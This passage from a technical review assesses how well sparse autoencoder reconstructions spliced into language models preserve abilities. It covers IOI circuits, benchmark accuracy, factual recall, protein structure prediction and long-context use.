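Refitted readouts show the same unevenness. Deshpande drew 4,096 random readouts for groups of 128 tokens and checked which dictionary of each pair preserved each readout better. The readout-trained dictionary was clearly better for 67% to 69% of them and clearly worse for 9% to 10%, and the rest showed no clear difference. A readout's gain in one pair barely predicted whether it would gain in another. 32.7% gained in all three pairs, compared with the 31.8% expected if the pairs were independent. Random readouts aren't meaningful tasks, so these percentages don't measure how many real abilities would suffer. They show that an 11% average improvement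 can include many individual losses, and that those losses are hard to predict from an earlier training run.

Better readouts also did not make the individual features more useful. Deshpande trained another pair of dictionaries on Pythia-160M, another small model, and used a handful of features at a time to recognize 60 families of concepts. The readout-trained dictionary did slightly worse, by 0.004 AUROC.

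### Dictionaries trained on the task and on web text

Makelov and colleagues also used IOI to test dictionaries in GPT-2 small, but they spliced at attention heads, not into the residual stream. They wanted to compare a dictionary with the best one could reasonably hope for on a known task, so they built what they call a supervised dictionary from facts about each prompt that the name-finding procedure depends on: the indirect object's name, the subject's name, and which comes first.

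The feature for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts. To reconstruct an activation, one starts from the overall average and adds the three features that apply:

x̂ = average + (indirect object's name) + (subject's name) + (order of the names)

This dictionary needs no training by gradient descent and uses only three features per activation. If it works, a sparse reconstruction can support the task, so the task itself doesn't explain why an SAE does worse. The comparison may still be unfair in one respect, because an SAE could split the same information into different features. Makelov and colleagues therefore scored whole reconstructions, so that the scores wouldn't depend on what the individual features mean.

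To test sufficiency, they used an ordinary splice, replacing the activations of a group of heads that do the same job, such as the name movers, with reconstructions. They then divided the resulting mean logit difference by the original model's, which was about 3.3 on their prompts. A score of 1 means the reconstructions support the task as well as the real activations do.

The test of necessity asks whether the error term can do the task without the reconstruction. They removed the reconstruction and put the average activation in its place, leaving the error term where it was. If the error term contains nothing useful, this should do as much damage as replacing the whole activation with the average, a procedure called mean ablation. The score is

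necessity = 1 − |R − M| / |D − M|

where D is the original logit difference, M the one after mean ablation, and R the one after removing only the reconstruction. Suppose D is 3.3, M is 0.3 and R is 0.9. The score is then 1 − 0.6/3.0, or 0.8, which means that the error term still supports a fifth of the performance that mean ablation destroys. The two tests complement each other because the model may contain spare copies of the same information. A dictionary could pass the sufficiency test and still leave useful information in its error term.

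The supervised dictionaries did well on both tests. Makelov and colleagues then tested basic SAEs, which penalize the sum of the code's entries. Those trained on activations from IOI prompts also did well, but those trained on activations from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, did not. An earlier version of the paper, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), however, described the IOI-trained dictionaries as significantly worse than the supervised ones, though not catastrophically so, and the web-trained ones as notably worse still.

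Makelov and colleagues say the likely reason is that IOI prompts fit the task much better than general web text. This is plausible, because a dictionary for IOI prompts has to represent a few hundred names in a few sentence patterns, while a dictionary for web text has to cover everything people write about. But the dictionaries also differed in how many features were active per activation, mostly up to 25 for the IOI-trained ones and between 2 and 12 for the web-trained ones. Makelov and colleagues also selected the IOI-trained dictionaries partly for how much of the logit difference they recovered, which gave them an advantage on a test that measures the same thing.

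The web-trained dictionaries weren't good by average measures either. Most recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss on web text, with mean ablation counted as zero. That scale is stricter than one based on zero ablation, but the lower end is poor on any scale. The dictionaries' failure on IOI therefore doesn't show that a dictionary with good average scores can fail a task. It does show that dictionaries suited to a task can do much better on it than general ones, so a tester should find out what text a dictionary was trained on before relying much on its task score.

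Makelov and colleagues remark that, among the web-trained dictionaries, those with fewer active features generally did better on the IOI tests, even when they recovered less of the loss on web text. Average scores would then again rank dictionaries in the wrong order for the task. But the paper gives no figures for this, and its IOI tests also include editing features to change the model's answer, so the remark may not apply to splices.

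Makelov and colleagues also found a reason why an SAE might neglect something a task needs. The signals that steer one name mover head's attention contain both the indirect object's name and the subject's. Removing either name changed the logit difference by about 0.5, so the two mattered about equally to the answer, but the indirect object's part of the signal was somewhat larger. At the best training setting, the SAEs had a recognizable feature for 81% to 85% of the indirect objects' names and for only 5% to 10% of the subjects' names. When the researchers artificially shrank the larger part, the SAEs learned more features for the smaller one, as one would expect from an objective that rewards copying large components. Size can therefore count for more than usefulness in training, though a name without its own feature isn't necessarily lost from the reconstruction, since several vaguer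 features could represent it together.

### Reconstruction error and the effects of combined features

*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) compares six dictionaries at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. It tests whether the effects of features add up. For example, if removing one feature lowers a logit difference by 0.2 and removing another lowers it by 0.3, additive effects would mean that removing both lowers it by 0.5. The effects need not add up, because the layers after the dictionary are nonlinear.

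For each prompt, they removed hundreds of random subsets of the most active features and measured the model's behavior each time. They then fitted a simple additive model to some of the subsets and used it to predict the effects of removing others. One measure of failure, the sign error, is how often the additive model wrongly predicted whether removing a subset would raise or lower the behavior score. Another, selection regret, is how far the subset predicted to be best fell short of the actual best.

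Reconstruction error was almost useless for predicting either. The table gives rank correlations over 1,800 measurements per behavior, pooled from the six dictionaries.

| Behavior | Reconstruction error and sign error | Reconstruction error and selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.080 | 0.011 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | −0.114 | 0.005 |
| IOI | −0.013 | 0.028 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for just over 1% of the variation in ranks, and its direction is unexpected, since prompts with worse reconstructions had slightly fewer sign errors. A direct measure of how far the features' effects depart from simple addition had stronger correlations, between 0.20 and 0.43.

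Ma and colleagues' experiment tests how well one can predict the effects of removing features, not how well the model performs when it runs on a dictionary's reconstructions. They kept the error term in the activation throughout, so with all the features present the model behaved normally, however bad the reconstruction was. They considered rebuilding the activation from the retained features alone, but chose not to because that would have mixed the effect of losing the error term with the effects of the features. A dictionary could therefore do well on their test even if the model failed at IOI when running on its reconstructions, or do badly even if the spliced model worked perfectly.

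## How much knowledge and benchmark accuracy survives?

In the few published tests, models running on one dictionary's reconstructions kept between 79% and 97% of their above-chance accuracy on two large multiple-choice benchmarks. One small chat model did no worse at school mathematics than it did without reconstructions. Recall of single facts varied much more. GPT-2 small still answered about 95% of a set of questions about cities correctly with one dictionary, but only about half with another at the same layer.

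### Multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2

Chen and colleagues made the widest comparison, using Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. To show that fine-tuning a model around a dictionary doesn't harm its general abilities, they also tested the original models with and without the dictionary's reconstructions spliced in.

Two of their benchmarks are large enough to give precise scores. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible of four endings to a short passage. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

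| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy (%) | Spliced accuracy (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 79% |
| MMLU | Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 87% |
| MMLU | Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 97% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma-2-2B | 55.0 | 50.9 | 86% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma-2-9B | 61.2 | 58.3 | 92% |
| HellaSwag | Gemma-2-27B | 65.3 | 61.0 | 89% |

The accuracies have standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of the drops, although the 27B model's drop on MMLU is the least certain. Each retention figure is uncertain by one or two percentage points. On MMLU, retention clearly rises with model size. On HellaSwag, the 9B model retains three points more than the 27B model, but that difference could be chance. It is much clearer that the splice affected the two tasks differently. The 2B model lost a larger share of its MMLU score and the 27B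 model lost a larger share of its HellaSwag score, so no single retention figure describes either model.

On HellaSwag, the splice lowered the 27B model's score by 4.3 points, slightly more than its lead over the original 9B model. On MMLU, the splice lowered the score by 1.2 points, compared with a 2.1-point lead over the 9B model.

The scoring may explain part of the difference between the tasks. Testers usually score MMLU by which letter the model chooses, and HellaSwag by the probability the model gives to every token of each ending. HellaSwag is therefore closer to ordinary text prediction, where small errors on many tokens add up. On MMLU, the model's answer changes only if the splice shifts the scores by more than the margin between the two best options, and larger models may have wider margins. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also report only accuracy, so we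 don't know exactly how many answers changed. For the 2B model on MMLU, at least 5.1% of answers changed, and more if the splice also corrected some wrong ones.

### Differences between the dictionaries

The MMLU results may not mean that larger models withstand splicing better, because the three models' dictionaries almost certainly differed in more than the model they came from. Chen and colleagues don't state which dictionaries they used for the benchmarks. Elsewhere they use the residual stream at layer 12 by default, and for their comparison of model sizes they specify dictionaries with about 16,000 features and an L0 near 70. They took these from a public collection. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes that collection as covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models but only some layers of the 27B model.

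AlphaNeural's *gemma scope*, a copy of the collection's model card, lists dictionaries for the 27B model only at layers 10, 22 and 34, and only with about 131,000 features. If the 27B dictionary came from this collection, it can't have been at layer 12 or had 16,000 features. It would also have been trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for the small dictionaries for the other two models.

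Gemma 2's activations have 2,304, 3,584 and 4,608 dimensions in the 2B, 9B and 27B models, so the dictionaries would have had about 7, 5 and 28 features per dimension. The relative depth may also have differed, since layer 12 is close to the middle of the 2B model's 26 layers but less than a third of the way through the 9B model's 42. The 27B model's good MMLU result could be due to its much larger dictionary, though a larger dictionary should have helped on HellaSwag too.

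The newer Gemma Scope 2 collection allows a better test of the effect of model size. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, it has dictionaries for every layer of every Gemma 3 model up to 27B, including the chat models. A tester could compare the models at the same relative depth and L0, with either the same number of features or a similar number per dimension. There appears to be no published benchmark comparison of this kind.

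### Loss and benchmark accuracy

Chen and colleagues also trained their own dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, with 64 active features at layer 12. It raised the loss by 0.12 nats, from 2.476 to about 2.60, which means the probability of the correct token fell by an average of 11%. If the dictionary in the benchmark test was about as good, a drop of that size accompanied the loss of a fifth of the model's above-chance MMLU score.

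High loss recovered is weak support for claims about what a model knows or does. In Chen and colleagues' test, Gemma-2-9B lost 13% of its above-chance MMLU score, probably with a Gemma Scope dictionary. Researchers still sometimes treat a good loss score as enough. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports high loss recovered for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,384 features at every layer of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, and takes this as confirmation that the reconstructions "preserve the model's predictive behavior across all layers". That may be correct for predicting text.

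### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Chen and colleagues report four scores. BLEU, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 compare the wording of the model's answer with reference answers. In the usual version, an answer counts as correct if it overlaps more with the true references than with the false ones. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the one true option in a list the highest probability. The table gives the original score, then the spliced score, each with its standard error.

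| Score | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 30.4 ± 1.6 → 29.9 ± 1.6 | 43.8 ± 1.7 → 40.9 ± 1.7 | 41.1 ± 1.7 → 40.9 ± 1.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 26.9 ± 1.6 → 28.2 ± 1.6 | 42.7 ± 1.7 → 39.0 ± 1.7 | 40.9 ± 1.7 → 41.0 ± 1.7 |
| ROUGE-2 | 25.6 ± 1.5 → 24.8 ± 1.5 | 38.3 ± 1.7 → 33.4 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 1.7 → 37.1 ± 1.7 |
| MC1 | 24.1 ± 1.5 → 23.1 ± 1.5 | 30.5 ± 1.6 → 27.1 ± 1.6 | 33.8 ± 1.7 → 30.2 ± 1.6 |

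The TruthfulQA results don't show whether truthfulness declined. Nine of the twelve scores fell and three rose. If the errors are independent, the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The largest drop, 4.9 points for the 9B model on ROUGE-2, is then about two standard errors, which is not surprising among twelve comparisons. The 9B model did fall on all four scores, but three of them are based on the same written answers, so they aren't independent evidence. TruthfulQA also has far fewer questions than MMLU, so a drop as large as the one on MMLU would be barely distinguishable from noise.

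### Phi-3 Mini and school mathematics

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft. Their main experiments strengthen features linked to refusal, but an appendix gives benchmark scores for the model with a dictionary spliced in and no features edited. One benchmark is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its working.

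| Benchmark | Original accuracy (%) | Spliced accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.80 | 66.46 | −2.34 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | 65.00 | 66.25 | +1.25 |
| GSM8K | 82.50 | 85.67 | +3.17 |

Retention on MMLU is 95%, with chance accuracy at 25%. The steered runs add the error term back, but the unsteered run presumably leaves it out, since its scores differ from the original model's.

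The GSM8K score is the most informative of the three because one early mistake can spoil a whole written solution, so a splice that often disturbed the calculation should have lowered the score. The 3.17-point rise is less meaningful. O'Brien and colleagues report no standard errors, but the rise is about two standard errors if they used the standard test set of 1,319 problems. They also saw a larger gain in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from 78.85% to 83.93%, when they set one refusal feature to a low value. That run apparently kept the error term, so gains of this size can occur in their tests without any reconstruction error.

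O'Brien and colleagues tested their dictionary under favorable conditions. They trained dictionaries at six layers and chose layer 6 of 32 because its training loss was far lower than at the others. The training data contained real conversations and the safety prompts from one of their benchmarks, all in the model's own chat format. The dictionary had 24,576 features, of which 32 were active per token. They conclude that splicing in the dictionary's reconstructions leaves benchmark performance largely unaffected. This is consistent with their scores but may not hold at other layers or for dictionaries trained only on web text.

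When O'Brien and colleagues fixed the strongest refusal feature at a high value, MMLU accuracy fell to 35.98%, even with the error term in place. The steered model had become much more likely to choose option C regardless of the question, though the correct answers were spread about evenly over the four letters. Part of the drop may therefore come from a bias towards one letter rather than lost knowledge. An ordinary splice could cause a weaker bias of the same kind, and an accuracy score alone wouldn't reveal it. Testers can check for it by counting how often the model chooses each letter or by shuffling the options. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report such a check for an unsteered splice, and O'Brien and colleagues also give no refusal rates for it.

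### Why single facts may be fragile

Benchmarks such as MMLU test a mix of knowledge, reasoning and test-taking skill. Recalling a single fact about a person or place is a narrower ability, and there are reasons to expect dictionary reconstructions to damage it.

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates recall with the words "Michael Jordan plays". In this idealized account, the model combines the two names into a representation of the athlete at the token "Jordan". In response, an MLP layer adds features for facts about him, such as the sport he plays. An attention head then carries this information to the last token, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

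A splice can lose the athlete if it comes before the MLP layer that adds the fact, or the sport if it comes after. Basketball comes up in far more texts than any one athlete does, so a dictionary is less likely to have a feature for the athlete. The same holds for places. The cities in *RAVEL* (2024), a data set of facts about people, places and things, share 6 continents but are spread over 158 countries. As with the names in IOI prompts, several broader features might still identify a city together, but whether they do so precisely enough has to be tested.

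A model that loses the rare feature may still give the right kind of answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) ranked the words a model favored after "The Colosseum is in the country of", and Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. The prompt thus raises the scores of countries in general and of words connected with the Colosseum, and Italy gets both increases. If a splice weakened only the increase for words connected with the Colosseum, the model would probably still name a country, but perhaps the wrong one.

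### Cities in GPT-2 small

The most direct test of factual recall is in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024). They mainly studied whether editing features could change a city's country without changing its continent, but they also measured how much factual knowledge the model kept when it ran on unedited reconstructions.

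The test used 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small correctly named when the prompt included five examples. The original model therefore scores 100%, and the spliced model's score is the share of correct answers that survive. Each city's name is a single token, so the model doesn't have to combine several tokens into one name. The splice replaced the residual stream only at that token.

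The table shows results for two of the four dictionaries, a TopK dictionary from OpenAI and one by Joseph Bloom that uses the older penalty on the sum of the code's entries. Chaudhary and Geiger report separate scores for a country set and a continent set. The squared error is for the country set.

| After layer | OpenAI: squared error | OpenAI: country / continent accuracy | Bloom: squared error | Bloom: country / continent accuracy |
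|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 103 | 96% / 96% | 401 | 94% / 89% |
| 1 | 152 | 95% / 95% | 551 | 56% / 47% |
| 3 | 330 | 92% / 89% | 876 | 71% / 78% |
| 5 | 644 | 88% / 90% | 937 | 77% / 86% |
| 7 | 1,219 | 79% / 70% | 4,641 | 88% / 77% |
| 9 | 2,305 | 91% / 96% | 27,878 | 67% / 51% |
| 10 | 3,297 | 97% / 98% | 532,813 | 23% / 3% |
| 11 | 4,834 | 100% / 100% | 846,887 | 100% / 100% |

Recall is perfect in the last row despite enormous errors because the reconstruction at the city's name can't affect the answer there. Layer 11 is the last layer of GPT-2 small, so nothing after it can move information from the city's name to the end of the prompt, where the model answers. The scores at layers 8 to 10 are probably too high for a similar reason, since Chaudhary and Geiger note that knowledge about the city moves away from its name after layer 7. The earlier layers are a better test, and there the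 model kept between 70% and 96% of its answers with the OpenAI dictionary and between 47% and 94% with the Bloom dictionary.

The country score was slightly higher than the continent score at most layers, the opposite of what one might have expected from the rarity argument. This is weak evidence against the argument, because each set may contain both kinds of question and the samples are small. The percentages come from 112 and 128 prompts about no more than 40 cities, so a few cities can move a score by several points.

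Apollo Research trained the other two dictionaries with an objective that includes the output KL. For one of them, the objective also includes a term that keeps the activations in later layers close to the original. At layer 9, the dictionary without this extra term had more than twice the squared error of OpenAI's on the country set but slightly better recall, 95% against 91%. At layer 5, both Apollo dictionaries had more than twice the Bloom dictionary's error, and their recall was slightly better on the country set and worse on the continent set. Chaudhary and Geiger call this weak evidence that training on the model's output helps to preserve its abilities.

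At layer 1, however, the dictionary with the extra term reduced recall to 1% on the country set and 0% on the continent set. This could be an extreme case of a dictionary that preserves average predictions but destroys an ability. But the same type of dictionary kept about 90% of the answers at layer 9, and the paper doesn't report the loss gap or output KL at layer 1. A technical fault, such as activations on the wrong scale, could also cause this. Running the dictionary on ordinary text would help distinguish the two explanations.

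### Untested facts, subjects and code

Larger collections of facts exist, but no published test appears to run them on a spliced model without also editing features. The closest is a RAVEL test in the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, which leaves out the error term and uses questions about cities and Nobel Prize winners. The test also edits features to change one attribute and keep the others, so a low score could come from a bad reconstruction or a bad edit. Running the same prompts without the edit would separate the two. Karvonen and colleagues had already selected 500 entities and 90 prompt templates for which the model predicts well, so this would take little extra work.

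CounterFact, a set of statements such as "iPhone was developed by Apple", each with a false alternative to the last word, would be another good choice. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) selected 10,000 statements that a model completed correctly with a single token. With so many items, a tester could compare rare and common subjects and measure how much the splice reduces the margin between the true and the false word.

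No one appears to have published scores for spliced models on programming tasks or individual MMLU subjects either, including in 2025 and 2026. O'Brien and colleagues break MMLU down by subject only for their steered model, which got worse in every broad category, including mathematics. Their GSM8K score seems to be the only direct result on arithmetic.

### Protein structure

Dictionaries can also be tested on language models of proteins. ESM2 is a transformer trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, rather than words. A second network, ESMFold, uses ESM2's activations to predict the protein's physical shape in three dimensions.

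In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) fed reconstructions from layer 36, the last layer of the 3-billion-parameter ESM2, into ESMFold. ESMFold normally uses every layer, so they ablated the others to ensure it could not get the missing information from them. They measured the typical distance between predicted and experimentally determined atom positions in ångströms (1 Å is one ten-billionth of a meter).

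| Input to ESMFold | Average error (Å) |
|---|---|
| All layers, original | 3.1 ± 2.5 |
| Layer 36 only, original | 2.9 ± 2.1 |
| Layer 36 only, reconstruction | 3.2 ± 2.6 |
| All layers ablated | 15.1 ± 5.9 |

The reconstruction thus added 0.3 Å to an error of 2.9 Å. On a scale where full ablation is 0% and the original layer 36 is 100%, it scored about 98%. Like loss recovered, this scale makes high scores easy to reach because full ablation performs so badly. An average error of 5 Å would still score 83%.

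Structure prediction may survive when amino acid prediction does not. At layer 18, dictionaries with fewer than 10 active features raised ESM2's loss by about 2.5 to 3.0 nats. Guessing evenly among the 20 standard amino acids gives a total loss of only 3.0 nats, so the spliced model probably did no better than guessing. At layer 36, 8 to 32 active features were enough for reasonable structure predictions. These results aren't directly comparable, because they come from different layers and a reconstruction spliced in at layer 18 has to pass through 18 more layers.

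The test proteins were relatively easy for the model. Parsan and colleagues started with 34 targets from CASP14, a structure prediction contest, and kept only 17 after excluding long proteins and those on which ESMFold's own error was above 10 Å.

The two sets of predictions also differ in ways that the average error doesn't show. The structures predicted from the reconstruction differed from those predicted from the original layer 36 by 3.1 ± 4.4 Å on average, about as much as either differed from experiment. This difference would be close to zero if the splice had changed little, though Parsan and colleagues take it as confirmation that the reconstruction preserves structural information. The spread is larger than the average, which suggests that most predictions changed only slightly and a few changed a great deal.

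## Does the ability to use and learn from the context survive?

In the tests so far, models keep only some of their ability to use context. With a dictionary spliced into an early layer, GPT-2 small could still complete short passages almost as well as before, but it got almost nothing right when the passage was twenty sentences long, probably because the dictionaries were trained on texts only 128 tokens long. Nobody appears to have tested how well a spliced model learns a new task from examples in its prompt.

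### Three uses of the context

The LAMBADA benchmark consists of passages a few sentences long. People can guess the last word of each passage if they read the whole passage, but not if they read only the last sentence.

A model may also have to find and repeat something from the earlier text, such as a name or a number. The IOI task is a simple case, with prompts only a sentence long.

The third use is in-context learning, where the model works out a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", it should continue with "slow".

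Copying is the best understood of the three. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, these heads predict B. An earlier head records, at the position of B, that the previous token was A. When A appears again, a later head attends to positions with that record and copies the token there. A reconstruction spliced in between the two heads therefore has to preserve the record of the previous token at every position.

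Dictionaries can learn features for copying. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports features in GPT-2 small that are active when at least two tokens in a row match earlier text, as in "ABC ... AB". But even if a dictionary has such a feature, its reconstruction may still be too inaccurate for later heads to use.

### Short and long passages in GPT-2 small

In the most direct test of context use, from 2024, experimenters took Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, which had been trained on 128-token stretches of web text. They inserted one dictionary at a time into the model and ran the model on 1,000 items from each of two benchmarks.

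The two tasks were LAMBADA and the common-noun part of the Children's Book Test, in which the model reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a missing noun in the next one.

| Benchmark | Original accuracy | Early-layer splices | Late-layer splices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 26.6% | Little change | Clearly lower |
| Children's Book Test | 41.9% | About 0% | About two thirds of the original |

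On LAMBADA, splices at later layers did more damage. Average loss on web text followed roughly the same pattern, rising with each layer up to layer 10. On the Children's Book Test, splices at earlier layers did more damage.

Context length is the most likely explanation, because the experimenters also varied it directly by running the model on web texts of 1,024 tokens and measuring the effect of the splices at each position. The reconstruction error, the number of active features and the loss gap were all normal up to about position 128, then rose steeply, especially in roughly the first four layers. In later layers, the loss gap stayed fairly low up to about position 200. The two benchmarks alone are weaker evidence because they also differ in the type of question.

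Part of the cause may be how GPT-2 represents position. It has a separate learned vector for each position in the text and adds it to the token's embedding. A dictionary trained on 128-token stretches never receives the vectors for later positions. At the model's input, the activation is just the sum of the two vectors, so an unfamiliar position vector is the most obvious possible source of error. In later layers, the activations are about ten times as large and position vectors make up only a small part of them, so one of the experimenters doubted that position vectors explained the errors there. A simple test at the input would encode only the token's embedding and add the correct position vector back after decoding.

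Unusually large activations may be a second cause. On the Children's Book Test, some prompts produced them in about layers 2 to 5, and splicing at those layers often made the right answer far less likely. On web text, activations late in the text were slightly smaller than earlier ones, so size can't explain the failures there.

The change in loss on LAMBADA was also a poor guide to which models answered correctly. The experimenters divided the items into four groups: those both models got right, those both got wrong, those only the original got right, and those only the spliced model got right. The change in loss had roughly the same distribution in all four groups, and so did the reconstruction error. The loss appears to have been averaged over the whole passage, which would make this unsurprising. The change in the probability of the right answer did differ between the groups.

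Comparing layers gives a similar result. Splices at layers 10 and 11 led to about the same loss on LAMBADA, but the model got fewer answers right with the splice at layer 11, even though that splice had the lower loss on web text. On some items, the right answer became less likely but was still the model's top choice, because the other answers became less likely by even more. No particular items did worse at every layer, and a splice at one layer could make an answer more likely while a splice at another made it less likely.

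### Longer texts in newer models

The 128-token limit may be specific to those dictionaries, or to GPT-2. Most newer models, including Gemma, Llama and Pythia, represent position inside the attention calculation instead of adding position vectors to the residual stream. This removes one reason for a dictionary to fail at unfamiliar positions.

Lieberum and colleagues measured error by token position for dictionaries in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. In the residual stream, the error rose quickly over the first few tokens and then gradually leveled off. Other layers and models gave similar curves. The loss gap was too noisy for a clear trend, though it seemed slightly smaller for the first few tokens. The curves show no sign of a sudden failure like the one in GPT-2 small, but they don't cover texts longer than those tested.

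A rising average error can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan tested a published dictionary for Pythia-160M on texts of three lengths. The table shows the share of variance the dictionary left unexplained, first in total and then excluding the single dominant direction.

| Text length (tokens) | Share of variance in the dominant direction | Unexplained, total | Unexplained, outside that direction |
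|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 87.6% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 66.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 33.0% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The total error increased fivefold, but the error outside the dominant direction fell slightly. The dominant direction is easy to reconstruct, which lowers the total error, but this effect is weaker in longer texts because the direction accounts for less of their variance. Someone who looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that this dictionary fails on long texts.

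Even a constant reconstruction error doesn't prove that the spliced model can use distant text, because information about a sentence 1,000 tokens back may make up a tiny part of an activation's variance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes keeping features partly active after the token that triggered them, so that the reconstruction can draw on earlier tokens as well as the current one. This could help, but a separate test would be needed to show whether it improves a spliced model's answers to questions about long texts.

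A useful experiment would be to train several dictionaries that differ only in the length of their training texts, for example 128, 1,024 and 8,192 tokens. The tester could then ask each spliced model the same questions, varying the amount of irrelevant text between the relevant passage and the question. No such comparison appears to exist, even for the dictionaries released in 2025 and 2026.

### Copying and retrieval under rounding errors

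Research on compression offers some indirect evidence about copying and retrieval. In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded activations to a few bits per number. In part of the study, they replaced the residual stream at a single layer with its rounded version, much as a splice replaces it with a reconstruction. They had the models copy repeated patterns of random tokens and look up values in a list of key-value pairs.

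Copying was much more robust than lookup. When rounding had raised perplexity by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 (a loss gap of 0.18 to 0.41 nats), the models kept 96% of their accuracy at copying but only 55% at lookup. The lookup figure is less precise because even the original models got only 27% to 46% right on that task.

The kind of error mattered as well as its size. Rounding to three bits left almost none of the copying ability, but random noise of the same size left 68%. Rounding turns many small values into zeros, which removes part of the signal, whereas random noise only blurs it. A dictionary that lacks a feature also removes part of the signal, though not the same part, so these percentages can't be used to predict the effect of a splice.

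Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded the inputs to all the matrix multiplications in each layer and gave the models ordinary questions. With settings chosen to keep perplexity low, accuracy fell by at most 6% on questions about a short passage in the prompt and by 8% to 15% on questions about long documents. On trivia questions with no passage, it fell by 10% to 17% in three of the four models. If dictionary errors act similarly, they should do less damage to reading an answer from a nearby passage than to recalling a fact or combining information from a long document.

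### Sparse dictionaries for stored context

The work closest to a direct test of dictionaries on long prompts was designed to save memory. While a transformer generates an answer, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every layer. Attention uses the keys to select which tokens to take information from, and the values contain that information. *Lexico* (Kim, Park et al., 2024) replaced each stored vector with a sparse sum of directions from a dictionary of 4,096.

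The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks from LongBench, a collection of long-text tests. In Qasper, the model answers questions about scientific papers. In TREC, it classifies questions after seeing examples, and the TriviaQA prompts also contain examples.

| Directions per vector | Qasper | TREC | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 22.5 | 72.5 | 91.7 |
| 24 | 21.7 | 72.5 | 91.6 |
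| 16 | 15.5 | 72.5 | 92.3 |
| 8 | 11.7 | 60.0 | 91.0 |

With 16 directions, the model lost almost a third of its Qasper score but none of its TREC score. The difference may depend on the model, because Mistral-7B-Instruct kept 97% of its Qasper score at the same setting. On the GSM8K math problems, with five worked examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy fell from 79.6% to 76.9% with 24 directions, to 75.1% with 14 and to 51.7% with 4.

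These results are encouraging for learning from examples, but the method disturbs the model less than an ordinary splice does. The model processes the whole prompt with its exact activations and uses the reconstructions only afterwards, as it generates text. The dictionary therefore doesn't affect the first token of the answer, which matters a great deal in a task like TREC, where the answers are short labels.

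Kim and colleagues also kept the vectors of the 128 most recent tokens exact, which helped considerably. With memory fixed at a quarter of the original, the model scored 17.8 on Qasper and 63.5 on TREC using 12 directions and a few hundred exact recent tokens, compared with 8.3 and 54.5 using 16 directions and no exact tokens.

Their dictionaries also reconstructed vectors more accurately than SAEs. They used a search that picks one direction at a time to reduce the remaining error, instead of a trained encoder. On Wikipedia text, the search had an average relative error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for an SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity. In one respect, though, their task was harder than a single splice, because they replaced vectors in every layer.

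The training text mattered here too. Kim and colleagues trained their dictionaries only on Wikipedia text, and when they let a smaller dictionary add new directions for vectors it reconstructed badly, Llama's GSM8K score rose from 72.9% to 77.4%. *FAD-KV* (2026) also updates its dictionaries while the model writes, on the grounds that long reasoning can produce activations unlike those in the training data.

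Models have continued to use long contexts well under other compression methods. In *LLM Inference in a Flash!* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B with 16 directions per token averaged 44.6 on LongBench, compared with 44.1 for the original. *VQKV* (2026), a looser parallel, replaces stored vectors with entries from a learned codebook. It kept a perfect score on a test of finding one planted piece of information in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. These results don't show what happens when the model processes the prompt itself using dictionary reconstructions.

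### Task vectors

*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) examined whether dictionaries can represent what a model learns from examples in its context. Most of the experiments used Gemma 1 2B, an 18-layer model, and 23 simple tasks such as giving opposites, translating words and naming capitals.

The experiments used task vectors. A task vector is the average of the residual stream at the arrow tokens in a middle layer, taken over many prompts with examples of the same task. Averaging cancels out much of what is specific to individual words and leaves what the prompts have in common. Adding this vector to the activation at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "fast →", made the right answer, "slow", more likely, although nothing in the prompt indicated the task.

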